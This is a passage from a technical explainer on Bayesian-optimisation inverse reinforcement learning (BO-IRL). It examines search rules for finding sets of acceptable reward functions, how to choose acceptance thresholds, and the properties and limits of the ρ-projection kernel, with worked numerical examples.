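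Finding the highest EI is itself an optimisation problem, because the EI surface usually has several peaks. Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2017) faced the same problem in a similar loop in *Query Efficient Posterior Estimation in Scientific Experiments via Bayesian Active Learning*, and evaluated their search rule on grids of between a thousand and a hundred million points. Such a grid is practical because a GP prediction does not require a policy. In the gridworld, BO-IRL's kernel needs only the returns of 60 stored trajectories (ten demonstrations and 50 random ones) under the new θ. The time to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of evaluated points, but is negligible for a hundred or so.

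In the gridworld, the kernel uses ten demonstrations, while the NLL uses all 50. The GP therefore overestimates the similarity of two reward functions that score those ten demonstrations similarly but differ on the other 40. This can waste evaluations, but it doesn't make the recorded NLLs wrong, because they are computed directly from the policies.

### What the search returns

BO-IRL returns the best reward function it has evaluated, possibly with others from the record, and the fitted GP. The record contains the NLLs that were calculated, and the GP uses them to estimate the NLL, with an uncertainty, at every point in the search space.

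Neither is a probability distribution over reward functions like the one Bayesian IRL computes. The GP's uncertainty is about an NLL that a computer could calculate given enough time. Even if the search removed all of this uncertainty by evaluating every point, many reward functions could still explain the demonstrations equally well.

EI selects points to find a lower NLL, so the number of evaluated points in a region doesn't measure the region's probability either. A region with thirty evaluations is not necessarily ten times as probable as one with three.

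A user can convert the surface into an approximate posterior by multiplying exp(−μ(θ)) by a prior and normalising the result, but the exponential magnifies errors in μ(θ). Under a uniform prior, the safe candidate, with a predicted NLL of 98, is about 400 times as probable as the uncertain one, with a predicted NLL of 104. If the uncertain candidate's true NLL is 92, one standard deviation below its prediction, that candidate is instead about 400 times as probable as the safe one. The conversion is therefore reliable only if the GP predicts the NLL to within about one unit wherever the NLL is low.

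Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that active learning with the GP could narrow down the candidates further. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), active learning means choosing the starting state of the next expert demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the reward as much as possible. BO-IRL would need the conversion before it could do the same.

### Search rules that aim at a set

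EI measures a candidate against the single best NLL, so it assigns little value to finding another good reward function. Suppose BO evaluates the uncertain candidate from the earlier example and finds an NLL of 92. The safe candidate, predicted at 98, is still within 10% of the best, but its EI is now almost zero. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) makes the same objection to BO in general, that it targets one best point and often concentrates too heavily on what already looks good. EI can still discover several good regions as a by-product of looking for the minimum, because a region attracts evaluations as long as it is uncertain enough.

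Kandasamy and colleagues tested how well EI maps a function with several peaks. In one test, which resembles tossing a coin that lands heads with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², the search has to estimate the posterior over θ after 500 tosses. This posterior has two peaks because θ and 1 − θ explain any sequence of tosses equally well, much as two reward functions can produce the same policy. In this test and a similar one with three peaks, the estimate from EI eventually stopped improving because most of the evaluations clustered near the maximum, with too few near the other peaks.

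If the goal changes, only the search loop's rule for choosing θ has to change. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) uses one algorithm to find either an optimum or a set of points. The algorithm reduces the uncertainty among the points that could still be the optimum or, when the goal is a set, among the points it has not yet classified.

#### Level-set estimation

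Level-set estimation tries to classify every point by whether the function there is above or below a threshold. For reward functions, points with an NLL below the threshold would be acceptable. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, illustrate the problem with a sensor that maps where algae in a lake exceed a safe level. They also mention finding the part of a parameter space that contains acceptable hypotheses, which is closer to IRL.

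Their algorithm gives every point an interval of b standard deviations on either side of the predicted value. If the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, apart from a small tolerance ε, the algorithm classifies the point. Otherwise it computes how far the interval extends beyond the threshold in each direction and takes the smaller distance as the point's ambiguity. It evaluates the most ambiguous point next and stops when it has classified every point.

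Gotovos and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every point ends up correctly classified for a threshold within ε of the intended one. The proof assumes that the function is a draw from the GP and requires wide intervals. For the 125,000-point gridworld grid at the hundredth evaluation, a 95% guarantee requires b ≈ 7. An earlier rule called straddle amounts to the same choice with b = 1.96 but has no guarantee.

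The list of points also becomes too long as parameters are added. Fifty values for each of ten parameters would give about 10¹⁷ points. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) replaces the list with a continuous space. According to the paper, if the search simply chooses the point whose classification as above or below the threshold is least certain, it can get stuck at a point whose value is almost exactly at the threshold, even when the GP already predicts that value precisely.

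Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) instead choose evaluations that should enlarge the region they can confidently identify as beyond the threshold. However, a large region of reward functions might contain little variety. In the gridworld, for example, any acceptable pair of θ0 and θ1 is acceptable at every value of θ2, so the region includes a line of reward functions with the same policy.

#### Active posterior estimation

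The method of Kandasamy and colleagues, which first appeared in 2015, fits a GP to the logarithm of likelihood times prior and converts it into a posterior. With a uniform prior, this is BO-IRL's surface turned upside down. Their main search rule chooses the point where the likelihood itself, rather than its logarithm, has the greatest variance. Written in terms of the NLL, it maximises

EV(θ) = exp(s² − 2μ) (exp(s²) − 1)

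When a reward function's NLL is very high, uncertainty about its exact value usually matters little, because the likelihood is close to zero either way. A more elaborate rule, which simulates how each possible evaluation would change the whole posterior, performed no better in the experiments.

The table compares this rule with EI and level-set estimation. It adds a third candidate with a predicted NLL of 110 and a standard deviation of 5, and sets the threshold at 110, 10% above the best NLL of 100. The ambiguities use b = 1.96.

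| Predicted NLL ± standard deviation | EI | Ambiguity | ½ log EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 ± 1 | 2.01 | −10.0 | −97.2 |
| 104 ± 12 | 3.05 | 17.5 | 40.0 |
| 110 ± 5 | 0.04 | 9.8 | −85.0 |

All three rules evaluate the candidate at 104 first. If its NLL turns out to be 115 and the predictions for the other two don't change, EI next chooses the candidate at 98, while the other two rules choose the one at 110. Level-set estimation skips the candidate at 98 because it has already accepted it. If the standard deviation at 110 were 1 instead of 5, posterior estimation would also choose the candidate at 98, because its likelihood is e¹² times larger and so it affects the posterior more than the borderline candidate at 110 does.

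For standard deviations above about 2, ½ log EV is close to s² − μ, so a standard deviation of 12 outweighs a difference of 144 in the NLL. Early in a search over reward functions, when the GP can be wrong by tens or hundreds of units, this rule would explore almost exclusively. Kandasamy and colleagues observed a similar initial phase of exploration in a two-parameter test with 100 evaluations. They ran their method for up to 1,600 evaluations on a real problem with three cosmological parameters, where other methods needed up to 20 to 30 times as many to be competitive. Even their method may therefore need more evaluations than BO-IRL's budget allows.

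*Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) avoids modelling the likelihood by training a neural network to estimate the posterior from simulated data. In IRL, however, simulating data would mean generating demonstrations for a candidate reward function, which would still require a policy.

#### Bayesian optimisation with a diversity constraint

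A user may want a few clearly different reward functions rather than a map of all the acceptable ones. Maus, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed ROBOT for problems of this kind in *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization*. The user chooses a distance measure δ and a minimum separation τ. If ROBOT were applied to the NLL, its first solution would be the reward function with the lowest NLL. Each later solution would be the reward function with the lowest NLL among those at least τ away from every earlier solution.

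ROBOT runs a local search for each solution, inside a box centred on the best point for that solution. The boxes grow after repeated successes and shrink after repeated failures. In every round, the first search's candidate can be anywhere in its box, but the second's must be at least τ away from it. The searches share one GP. After each round, ROBOT selects the solutions again from all the points evaluated so far, so a point found by one search can become the solution for another.

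In a simulated rover task with 60 parameters, ROBOT found three different routes around obstacles and took no longer to find the best one than a search for a single route did. In a lunar-landing task, Maus and colleagues searched for 20 different landing policies. They report in one place that this took three times as long as searching for one policy, and in another that it took six times as long, but both figures are far below the twentyfold increase from running 20 separate searches. A majority vote among the 20 policies landed safely in all 200 new environments, while policies from 20 separate searches that didn't require them to differ sometimes failed badly. However, the lunar-landing searches started from 1,024 random policies, more than ten times BO-IRL's entire evaluation budget in the gridworld.

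Choosing the diversity measure δ would be the hard part for reward functions. If δ were the distance between parameters, gridworld rewards that differ only in θ2 would count as diverse. Comparing the policies directly would avoid this, but ROBOT measures δ for many candidates before deciding which one to evaluate, and each check would require optimising a policy. The distance used in BO-IRL's kernel would be more practical because it needs only the returns of stored trajectories.

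The user can instead filter BO-IRL's record after the search, which takes less computation because it needs no further evaluations. They keep the reward function with the lowest NLL, then the next best one at least τ away, and so on. Maus and colleagues used this filter to compare ROBOT with ordinary BO. On the rover task, ordinary BO was poor at finding a single good route, but its best three different routes were better on average than those from a more locally focused method. A broad search can therefore find useful alternatives even when it isn't designed to, but this isn't guaranteed.

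None of these three approaches seems to have guided a search over reward functions, although an application under another name would be easy to miss. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* describes only one use of BO in its passage on IRL, the projection in BO-IRL.

### Choosing an acceptance threshold

Under any search rule, the user needs a threshold to decide which reward functions to report as acceptable. Without the expert's true reward, a 1% or 10% band has to start from the lowest NLL found so far, which can fall as the search continues. If the lowest NLL is 100 after 30 evaluations, a candidate at 108 is inside the 10% band. If the search later finds an NLL of 95, the limit falls from 110 to 104.5 and the candidate drops out. A search that misses the best region altogether will accept too many candidates, and the user won't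 be able to tell from its results.

Gotovos and colleagues studied the case where the threshold is a fixed fraction of the function's unknown maximum. The same reasoning works for a minimum. If the lowest possible NLL is between 94 and 100, a 10% limit is between 103.4 and 110. The algorithm can accept candidates that are certainly below 103.4 and reject those certainly above 110. A candidate known to lie between 105 and 108 cannot be classified until the search has located the minimum more precisely. Their algorithm therefore evaluates the point with the widest interval, which explores more than choosing the most ambiguous one. Their guarantee is for a fraction of a maximum and does not directly cover a percentage above a minimum.

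A percentage is also a poor way to define the band. For the driver who chose the route without left turns on all ten trips, suppose the search covers w between 0 and 10. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the NLL is lowest at w = 10, where it is almost zero. A band extending 10% above that minimum contains only values of w above about 9.95. But w = 3, with an NLL of 0.18, makes the ten trips only 17% less probable than w = 10 does.

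Accepting every reward function whose NLL is within a fixed gap of the lowest solves this problem. A gap of 3 includes any reward function under which the demonstrations are at least one twentieth as probable as under the best one. For the driver, that means every w above about 1.5. Unlike a percentage band, a fixed gap also doesn't widen when transitions are random.

Standard statistical theory gives a rough guide to how far the NLL of the true parameters may lie above the lowest NLL. If the demonstrations depend on two parameters, as in the gridworld once θ2 is set aside, this gap is at most g with probability of about 1 − exp(−g), so it is at most 3 about 95% of the time. If the lowest NLL were 74, a band of 1% would allow a gap of 0.74 and would miss the true reward function almost half the time, while a band of 10% would almost always include it. The theory assumes plenty of data, a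 correct model of the expert and a single smooth valley around the true parameters. It is less reliable when there are several separate valleys, or when the reward jumps at a boundary, as it does in the robot-arm task.

A narrow gap requires a precise GP. If the gap is 3 and the GP's standard deviation at an untried point is 12, the prediction is too uncertain to determine whether that point belongs in the set. Gotovos and colleagues proved a bound in which reducing the tolerance from 5 to 1 multiplies the number of evaluations by about 25, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50 or 100 evaluations, a user may have to accept only reward functions that the search has evaluated, and use the GP's predictions elsewhere as a guide to where others might be. The user can then test the accepted reward functions on a second set of demonstrations, kept out of the search, to find which ones fit the first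 set only by chance.

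## The ρ-projection and the kernel built on it

The predictions of the Gaussian process (GP) in BO-IRL depend on how its kernel measures similarity between reward functions. Standard kernels measure it by the distance between the functions' parameters. When Balakrishnan and colleagues first applied Bayesian optimisation to IRL with a standard kernel, they got poor results, which they traced to the kernel.

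### Why parameter distance is misleading

The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / (2l²))

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the parameters, and the length scale l sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at distance l and 0.01 at distance 3l. The Matérn kernel follows a different curve, which suits less smooth functions, but its correlation is also high for nearby parameters and close to zero for distant ones.

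In the coin gridworld this assumption fails in both directions. Two reward functions that differ only in θ2, which is −4 in one and 4 in the other, have the same policy and the same NLL, but with l = 2 their correlation is 0.0003. Evaluating one therefore gives the GP almost no information about the other, so the search may solve for the same policy again.

When θ0 = 1.25, the reward function with θ1 = 0.2 gives a two-coin cell about 1 more than an empty cell, and the one with θ1 = −0.2 gives it about 1 less. One agent therefore looks for coins and the other avoids them. But their parameters are only 0.4 apart, so their correlation is 0.98, and the GP predicts nearly the same NLL for both with little uncertainty.

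Changing the length scale cannot fix both errors. With l = 8, the correlation between the two equivalent reward functions rises to 0.61, but the correlation between the two opposite ones rises to 0.999. A separate length scale for each parameter would help with θ2, because a very long one makes the kernel ignore θ2. But θ1 needs a short length scale near zero, where a small change reverses the agent's goal, and a long one further out, where even an increase from 5 to 10 changes the reward for zero, one or two coins by at most 1.5. In Börlange, the bands of good reward functions run diagonally across the parameter space, and length scales along the axes cannot match their direction.

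### Comparing a demonstration with random trajectories

The ρ-projection replaces the parameters with a measure of how strongly a reward function prefers the expert's behaviour to random behaviour. It starts from one demonstration τ and M random trajectories τ′ that have the same starting state and length. Under the trajectory model, in which the probability of a trajectory is exp(R(τ))/Z(θ), the definition is

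ρ(θ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + Σ p(τ′))

where the sum runs over the M random trajectories. Every probability in this fraction contains the same factor 1/Z(θ). Multiplying the top and bottom by Z(θ) removes it:

ρ(θ) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′)))

Calculating ρ therefore takes M + 1 returns, with no policy and no partition function.

The middle line of the published derivation has a misprint that puts Z(θ) inside the exponential, as exp(R(τ)/Z(θ)), where it would not cancel. If the demonstration had a return of 1, a single random trajectory had a return of 0 and Z(θ) were 10, the misprinted line would give 0.52 instead of the correct 0.73. The first and last lines are right.

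When transitions are random, the trajectory model should also include the transition probabilities as a factor. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) includes them, but Balakrishnan and colleagues leave them out. With this factor, each exponential would have its own weight, and the weights would not cancel. The last line is therefore not exactly the ratio of probabilities in the definition when transitions are random, though it is still a usable measure of preference.

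With a single random trajectory, ρ is the logistic function of the difference in return:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Equal returns give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Skalse and colleagues use the same formula to model a person who compares two trajectories and sometimes picks the worse one. On this reading, ρ is the probability that a person judging by the candidate reward function would pick the demonstration over the random trajectory.

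Suppose a demonstration and a random trajectory differ only in that the demonstration visits five two-coin cells where the random trajectory visits five empty ones. Ignoring discounting, ρ is 0.993 for θ1 = 0.2 and 0.007 for θ1 = −0.2, so the two reward functions are near opposite ends of the projection's range. Changing θ2 changes both returns by the same amount, so ρ stays the same.

With M random trajectories, ρ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−Δ)), where the sum has one term for each trajectory. The random trajectories with the highest returns contribute most to the sum. A reward function that is zero everywhere gives ρ = 1/(M + 1).

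### The ρ-RBF kernel

One demonstration gives one number. With K demonstrations, each compared only with its own M random trajectories, a reward function becomes a list of K numbers between 0 and 1:

ρ(θ) = (ρ₁(θ), ρ₂(θ), …, ρ_K(θ))

The ρ-RBF kernel is the RBF kernel applied to these lists:

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖ρ(θ) − ρ(θ′)‖² / (2l²))

Suppose K = 10 and every demonstration gives the values from the coin example. The two opposite reward functions are about 3.1 apart, and with l = 0.5 their correlation is almost zero. The two that differ only in θ2 have a correlation of exactly 1. The length scale must suit the new space, where no two points can be more than √K apart. For K = 10, a length scale of 8 would give every pair of reward functions a correlation of at least 0.92.

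A reviewer asked Balakrishnan and colleagues whether the projection would take a lot of computation with many demonstrations. In the reply published by NeurIPS, they said that K affects only the calculation of the covariances, and that the computation grows linearly with K. In the simulated Börlange task, projecting one candidate requires calculating 20,010 returns. Rewards there are weighted sums of features, so a program can store each trajectory's discounted feature totals once and multiply them by each new candidate's weights. This takes far less computation than solving for a policy over 20,199 states.

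#### Why the kernel is valid

A GP cannot use just any measure of similarity. For any reward functions θ₁, …, θₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the kernel has to satisfy

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ) ≥ 0

because the left-hand side is the variance that the GP assigns to the weighted sum of their NLLs, and a variance cannot be negative. The RBF kernel satisfies this condition for any points in a space of any dimension. The values of ρ-RBF at θ₁, …, θₙ are the values of the ordinary RBF kernel at the points ρ(θ₁), …, ρ(θₙ), so the condition holds for them too. This argument uses nothing about ρ except that it always sends the same θ to the same point. Any other fixed map would also give a valid kernel, although not necessarily a useful one.

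The random trajectories therefore have to stay fixed during a search. If they were redrawn at every call, the distance between a reward function and itself could be nonzero, and the table of correlations could become inconsistent. Another reviewer objected that ρ was ill-defined because it depends on random trajectories, and suggested using an expected value. The authors replied that they fix the set in each run. This answers the objection about validity, but two runs with different random trajectories still have different kernels, and the difference is larger when M is small.

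Two reward functions with the same ρ also have identical rows in the GP's covariance matrix. Without the noise term, the matrix would have no inverse once the search had evaluated both. Their correlation is 1, so the GP predicts the same NLL at both points, and evaluating one removes all uncertainty about the other. If the two NLLs differ, the GP can fit the difference only as noise.

### How shaping affects ρ

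The main theoretical result for the projection is that it removes potential-based shaping when trajectories are long. Shaping changes a trajectory's discounted return by γᴸφ(s_L) − φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel. Over three steps, for example, the added amounts are

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)) = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

All M + 1 trajectories start in the same state, so exp(−φ(s₀)) is a common factor in ρ and cancels, just as the partition function did. The potentials of the end states do not cancel, because the trajectories can end in different places. If s_L is the demonstration's last state and s′_L is a random trajectory's, shaping turns ρ into

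ρ̂ = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′) + γᴸ(φ(s′_L) − φ(s_L))))

As L grows, γᴸ shrinks towards zero and ρ̂ approaches ρ, as long as the potentials are bounded.

Real trajectories are finite, so the remaining term can be large. Suppose that M = 1, the demonstration's return is 1 higher than the random trajectory's, and the random trajectory ends in a state whose potential is 1 higher than that of the demonstration's final state. Before shaping, ρ is 0.73. With trajectories of length 15, as in the gridworld, shaping lowers it to 0.69 if γ = 0.9 and to 0.53 if γ = 0.99. In the second case, the kernel's input shows almost no preference for the demonstration, although shaping has changed neither the optimal policy nor the Boltzmann policy.

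The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so shaping can change ρ by at most γᴸD/4, where D is the largest difference in potential between the demonstration's end state and the end state of any random trajectory. This bound holds for every M. If D = 1, guaranteeing a change below 0.01 takes 31 steps with γ = 0.9 and 321 steps with γ = 0.99. Potentials can be much larger than 1, and if D = 10, the same guarantee takes 53 and 550 steps.

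Skalse and colleagues' results for noisy comparisons depend on trajectory length in a similar way. Comparisons between complete, infinitely long trajectories cannot reveal shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state. The projection does not need this condition, because it never compares trajectories that start in different states. If a person can compare finite pieces of any length, however, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition and so reveal shaping.

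Shaping leaves ρ exactly unchanged when all the trajectories end in the same state, because the remaining potentials are then equal. The same is true when every trajectory reaches a terminal state, where the potential must be zero. Uniformly random trajectories rarely meet either condition.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give another exact case, where both reward functions depend only on the state. Their proof assumes that the two functions must then differ by a constant. A constant c adds c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) to every return. This term cancels for any length L, which is why changes to θ2 have no effect in the gridworld.

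The assumption holds if every state can follow every other state, but it can fail when movement is restricted. Suppose a road forks into two one-way streets and γ = 0.9. One reward function gives a reward of 1 in the second block of the left street, and another gives 0.9 in the first block. Both depend only on the state, and they differ by shaping, so they have the same policies. But a trajectory that stops as it reaches the second block collects nothing under the first function and 0.81 under the second. When this trajectory is compared with one down the right street, its ρ is 0.5 under the first function and 0.69 under the second. If it continued for one more step, its ρ would be 0.69 under both.

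One of the NeurIPS reviewers considered the shaping theorem trivial. The authors answered that it formalises the main idea behind the projection. The proof is short, but the remaining term is useful in practice because a user can work out from it how long the trajectories have to be.

### Reward functions with the same policy but different ρ

Shaping is only one way to change a reward function without changing its policy. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that, if the trajectory model is correct, the projection maps all policy-invariant reward functions to one point, whatever the source of the invariance. They reason that ρ depends only on the probabilities of certain fixed trajectories, and that policy-invariant reward functions give those trajectories the same probabilities.

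The second step does not follow, because probabilities in the trajectory model depend on returns, and two reward functions can have the same policy but different returns. If "policy-invariant" meant that the trajectory model makes identical predictions for both reward functions, the claim would be true by definition, but it would not cover every pair with the same policy.

A reviewer of Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper raised the example of scaling. Doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it doubles the difference in return, so a difference of 1 becomes 2 and ρ rises from 0.73 to 0.88. In their NeurIPS reply, the authors said that scaling "is not a valid form of policy invariance" because it changes the optimal stochastic policy, and that the projection should therefore separate the two reward functions.

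Whether this is a failure depends on how equivalence is defined. If two reward functions are equivalent whenever they have the same optimal policies, the projection fails because it separates R from 2R. The paper's introduction suggests this definition by describing policy invariance as keeping the optimal policy, and the shaping theorem it quotes also concerns optimal policies. If equivalence means having the same Boltzmann policy with α fixed, the reply is correct because scaling the reward changes that policy.

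The second meaning suits the kernel better. The GP has to predict the NLL, which changes when the rewards double, so it would predict less accurately with a kernel that merged R and 2R. But a user can't count clusters in the projected space to find out how many different optimal policies the candidates represent, because scaled copies of one reward function could form several clusters.

Random transitions cause a failure under both meanings. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the reward is 0 either way. The demonstration reached X, the random trajectory reached Y, and each lasted one step. Their returns are equal, so ρ = 0.5. Now change the reward to 1 for reaching X and −1 for reaching Y. The action's expected reward is still 0, so its Q-value, both kinds of policy and the NLL stay the same. But the difference in return is now 2, and ρ rises to 0.88.

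The problem comes from how the trajectory model treats luck. The authors' answer about scaling does not help, because the stochastic policy has not changed. Good and bad luck partly cancel over a long trajectory with many random steps, but the returns can still differ through luck alone. The problem cannot arise in Börlange, where every action has only one possible outcome.

Separating equivalent reward functions only costs extra evaluations. The RBF kernel makes this mistake as well, and on a larger scale in the gridworld.

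### Whether nearby points have similar NLLs

The second property claimed for the projection is that nearby points correspond to reward functions with similar NLLs. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* repeats this claim, stating that the method ensures the property. The GP relies on it for every prediction. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue informally that a high ρ means a strong preference for the expert's trajectories, so reward functions with similar likelihoods end up near each other.

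As worded, the argument is that reward functions with similar likelihoods map to nearby points. The GP needs the converse, that nearby points have similar likelihoods. The claim as worded is also false in general. With two demonstrations, one reward function might explain the first well and the second badly, giving ρ = (0.9, 0.1), and another might do the opposite, giving (0.1, 0.9). Their total NLLs can be equal although the points are far apart. Such cases again require extra evaluations but cause no false predictions.

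#### Differences outside the sampled trajectories

False predictions arise when two reward functions agree on every stored trajectory but differ elsewhere. Suppose the expert passes through a cell that no stored trajectory enters, and reward functions A and B differ only in that cell, where A gives a reward of 0 and B gives 10. Every stored trajectory has the same return under both, so ρ is the same and the kernel gives them a correlation of 1.

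Their policies differ. Suppose that under A, the expert's action beside the cell has a Q-value 1 higher than entering it. Under B, ignoring discounting, its Q-value is 9 lower than entering. With two available actions and α = 1, the probability of the expert's action falls from 73% to about 0.01%, which raises the NLL by 8.7. If ten demonstrations pass the cell, the NLLs of A and B differ by 87, but the GP treats them as equal.

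This error is worse than a needless evaluation because the search may never correct it. If the search evaluates B first and finds a high NLL, the GP also predicts a high NLL for A, with almost no uncertainty. The expected improvement at A is then close to zero, so the search is unlikely to evaluate A.

The projection is somewhat more reliable when the family of reward functions is small. In the gridworld, any parameter change that alters the reward of one cell also alters the reward of every other cell with the same number of coins. Any important change will therefore show up in the projection if the random trajectories visit cells of each kind. A neural network with thousands of weights could change the reward of one cell alone, so the trajectories would need much better coverage for the projection to be equally reliable.

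#### Saturation

The logistic function is almost flat at both ends. A difference in return of 5 gives ρ = 0.993, a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, and larger differences give values indistinguishable from 1 in practice. In the gridworld, a two-coin cell is worth 9.8 more than an empty one under the expert's own reward function, so a single extra visit raises ρ above 0.9999 when M = 1.

The ρ-projection can therefore map reward functions with very different NLLs to almost the same point. For example, suppose an expert gives 50 demonstrations, each with 14 decisions between a right action and a wrong one, and always chooses correctly. Each mistake would lower the total reward by 1 under one reward function and by 3 under another. The dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, and α = 1.

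| Cost of a mistake | NLL | Typical ρ, M = 5 | Typical ρ, M = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 34 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

With five random trajectories, the GP can barely distinguish these two reward functions. With 2,000, some trajectories make only a few mistakes. Their total reward is close to the demonstration's when the penalty for mistakes is small and far below it when the penalty is large, so ρ separates the two reward functions.

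Saturation near 0 does less harm and can even help. If the demonstrations collect many more coins than the random trajectories, ρ is close to 0 in most of the coin-avoiding half of the gridworld's search space, even for reward functions whose parameters are far apart. A few bad results there then lower the GP's predictions for much of that half, whereas with an RBF kernel the search would have to rule it out one small region at a time.

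The same levelling-off is a problem near 1, because the best reward functions are there. One remedy would be to apply the RBF kernel to log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which never levels off and, when M = 1, equals the difference in return. The kernel would still be valid, since any fixed map gives a valid kernel. But it would also spread out the bad reward functions, which there is little benefit in telling apart.

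### Random trajectories and the partition function

A third reviewer of Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper pointed out that the authors had not quantified the second property. The reviewer guessed that it might hold if ρ approached the probability of the demonstration, but thought this would need so many random trajectories that it would take as much computation as the partition function. Another reviewer asked whether the denominator of ρ already approximated the partition function, and noted that earlier methods had used random trajectories to do that.

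One of those methods is relative entropy IRL, in which Boularias and colleagues sample trajectories from an arbitrary policy and weight them as in the usual sampling estimate of the partition function. If the sampling policy and the baseline policy both choose actions uniformly, the weight of a sampled trajectory τ is exp(R(τ)) divided by the sum of exp(R) over the sample, which has the same form as ρ. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) also approximates the partition function with samples, drawn from a policy that improves during training.

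Balakrishnan and colleagues replied that ρ does not approximate the trajectory's probability, despite the similar form. The random trajectories all share the demonstration's starting state and length, so they may not cover the space of all trajectories, and their sum does not approximate Z(θ) even when M is large. The published paper repeats this answer almost word for word.

This is true of the values. Under a reward function that is zero everywhere, with four moves and 15 steps, a demonstration has a probability of about one in a billion given its starting cell, but its ρ with M = 5 is 1/6.

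But the two quantities are more closely related than the reply suggests. Rearranging the definition gives

(1 − ρ)/ρ = Σ exp(R(τ′)) / exp(R(τ))

As M grows, the sum on the right approaches M times the average of exp(R) over all trajectories that the random policy can produce. With A actions and deterministic transitions, the random policy is equally likely to choose each of the Aᴸ action sequences, so this average is the partition function for trajectories with that start and length, divided by Aᴸ. Taking logarithms gives

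log((1 − ρ)/ρ) ≈ log M − L log A − log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the demonstration among trajectories with its start and length. The first two terms are the same for every reward function. With a large enough M, ρ therefore rises and falls with the probability of the demonstration, and reward functions with the same ρ for every demonstration also have the same NLL under the trajectory model.

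The result also holds when transitions are random. The random trajectories come from the real dynamics, so likely outcomes already appear more often in the sum. The only new term in the formula is the logarithm of the demonstration's own transition probabilities, which is also the same for every reward function. Leaving the transition probabilities out of ρ therefore doesn't change the result in this limit.

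The reviewer's guess was therefore essentially correct, and it gives the second property a firmer basis than the paper's argument does. The link to the NLL in BO-IRL is still approximate, because BO-IRL scores single actions under π_θ instead of whole trajectories. The two scores can differ even when transitions are deterministic, as in the earlier example of three equally good routes.

The same reviewer was not convinced by the reply and asked whether the method needed Z(θ) after all if the starting state was fixed. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper but noted that the reply had not cleared up this reviewer's concerns, and asked the authors to elaborate. The authors are right on the narrow point, because M + 1 returns are enough to calculate ρ exactly. But the general guarantee that similar values of ρ mean similar NLLs requires a good estimate of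 the partition function.

### Choosing M and K

The choice of M sets the range of returns in which the projection is sensitive. If the demonstration beats every random trajectory by the same amount Δ, then

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − log M)))

The curve is steepest at Δ = log M, which is 1.6 for the gridworld's M = 5 and 7.6 for Börlange's M = 2,000. More random trajectories therefore help distinguish between reward functions that already favour the demonstration strongly. But the benefit grows slowly, because moving the steepest point from 7.6 to 15.2 would take four million random trajectories.

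Coverage is harder to achieve. In the example with 14 decisions, only one random trajectory in 16,384 makes no mistakes, so a sample of 2,000 includes one about 11% of the time. When mistakes cost 3, a single such trajectory lowers ρ from about 0.9 to at most 0.5. Even with M = 2,000, the value for that reward function therefore depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one. With 100 decisions, a sample of any practical size would almost never include one.

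This conflicts with the condition for removing shaping, which requires long trajectories. The conflict is mild when γ = 0.9, because a mistake after 50 steps counts for only 0.5% as much as an immediate one, so most later decisions hardly affect the return. When γ = 0.99, the same mistake still counts for about 61% as much. Trajectories then have to be hundreds of steps long to suppress the remaining potentials, and random behaviour is least likely to produce useful comparisons at such lengths.

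Some evidence suggests that a small sample can still be useful. Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a 50×50 grid with ten demonstrations of 100 steps each, and it needed only ten uniformly random trajectories to learn a reward function similar to the expert's. Their algorithm used the sample to decide how to adjust the reward weights, so the estimate only had to give a good direction for the adjustment. A kernel in BO-IRL also doesn't have to be exact, because the search evaluates every candidate it selects. But a poor kernel can make the GP overconfident, which can stop the search from ever selecting a good candidate.

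K sets how many numbers describe each reward function. With K = 1, the projection reduces the parameters to one number, so in a two-parameter family, curves of reward functions usually project to the same point. K should generally be at least as large as the number of parameters that affect behaviour. The searches used K = 10, well above the two such parameters in the gridworld and the three that BO-IRL learned in Börlange. The paper's plot of the projected gridworld rewards uses a 20-dimensional space, although the appendix gives K = 10 for the search.

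Even with enough dimensions, the chosen demonstrations may not represent the rest. In the simulated Börlange task, the kernel used only ten of the 635 demonstrations that the NLL used, and those ten could be short or similar trips. Increasing K reduces this risk. A user can check the choice by looking through the reward functions already evaluated for pairs that are close in the projected space but have very different NLLs. Many such pairs would mean that M or K is too small, or that ρ has saturated.

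## Other ways to measure similarity between reward functions

If episodes cannot end early, a kernel for BO-IRL should give a correlation of 1 to two reward functions that differ only by shaping or a constant, and a correlation below 1 to a reward function and the same function multiplied by two. The ρ-projection handles constants and scale correctly, but it removes the effect of shaping only when trajectories are long. Instead of using the ρ-projection, a kernel can average over known symmetries, compare policies directly, or convert every reward function to a standard form before measuring distances.

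### Averaging a kernel over known symmetries

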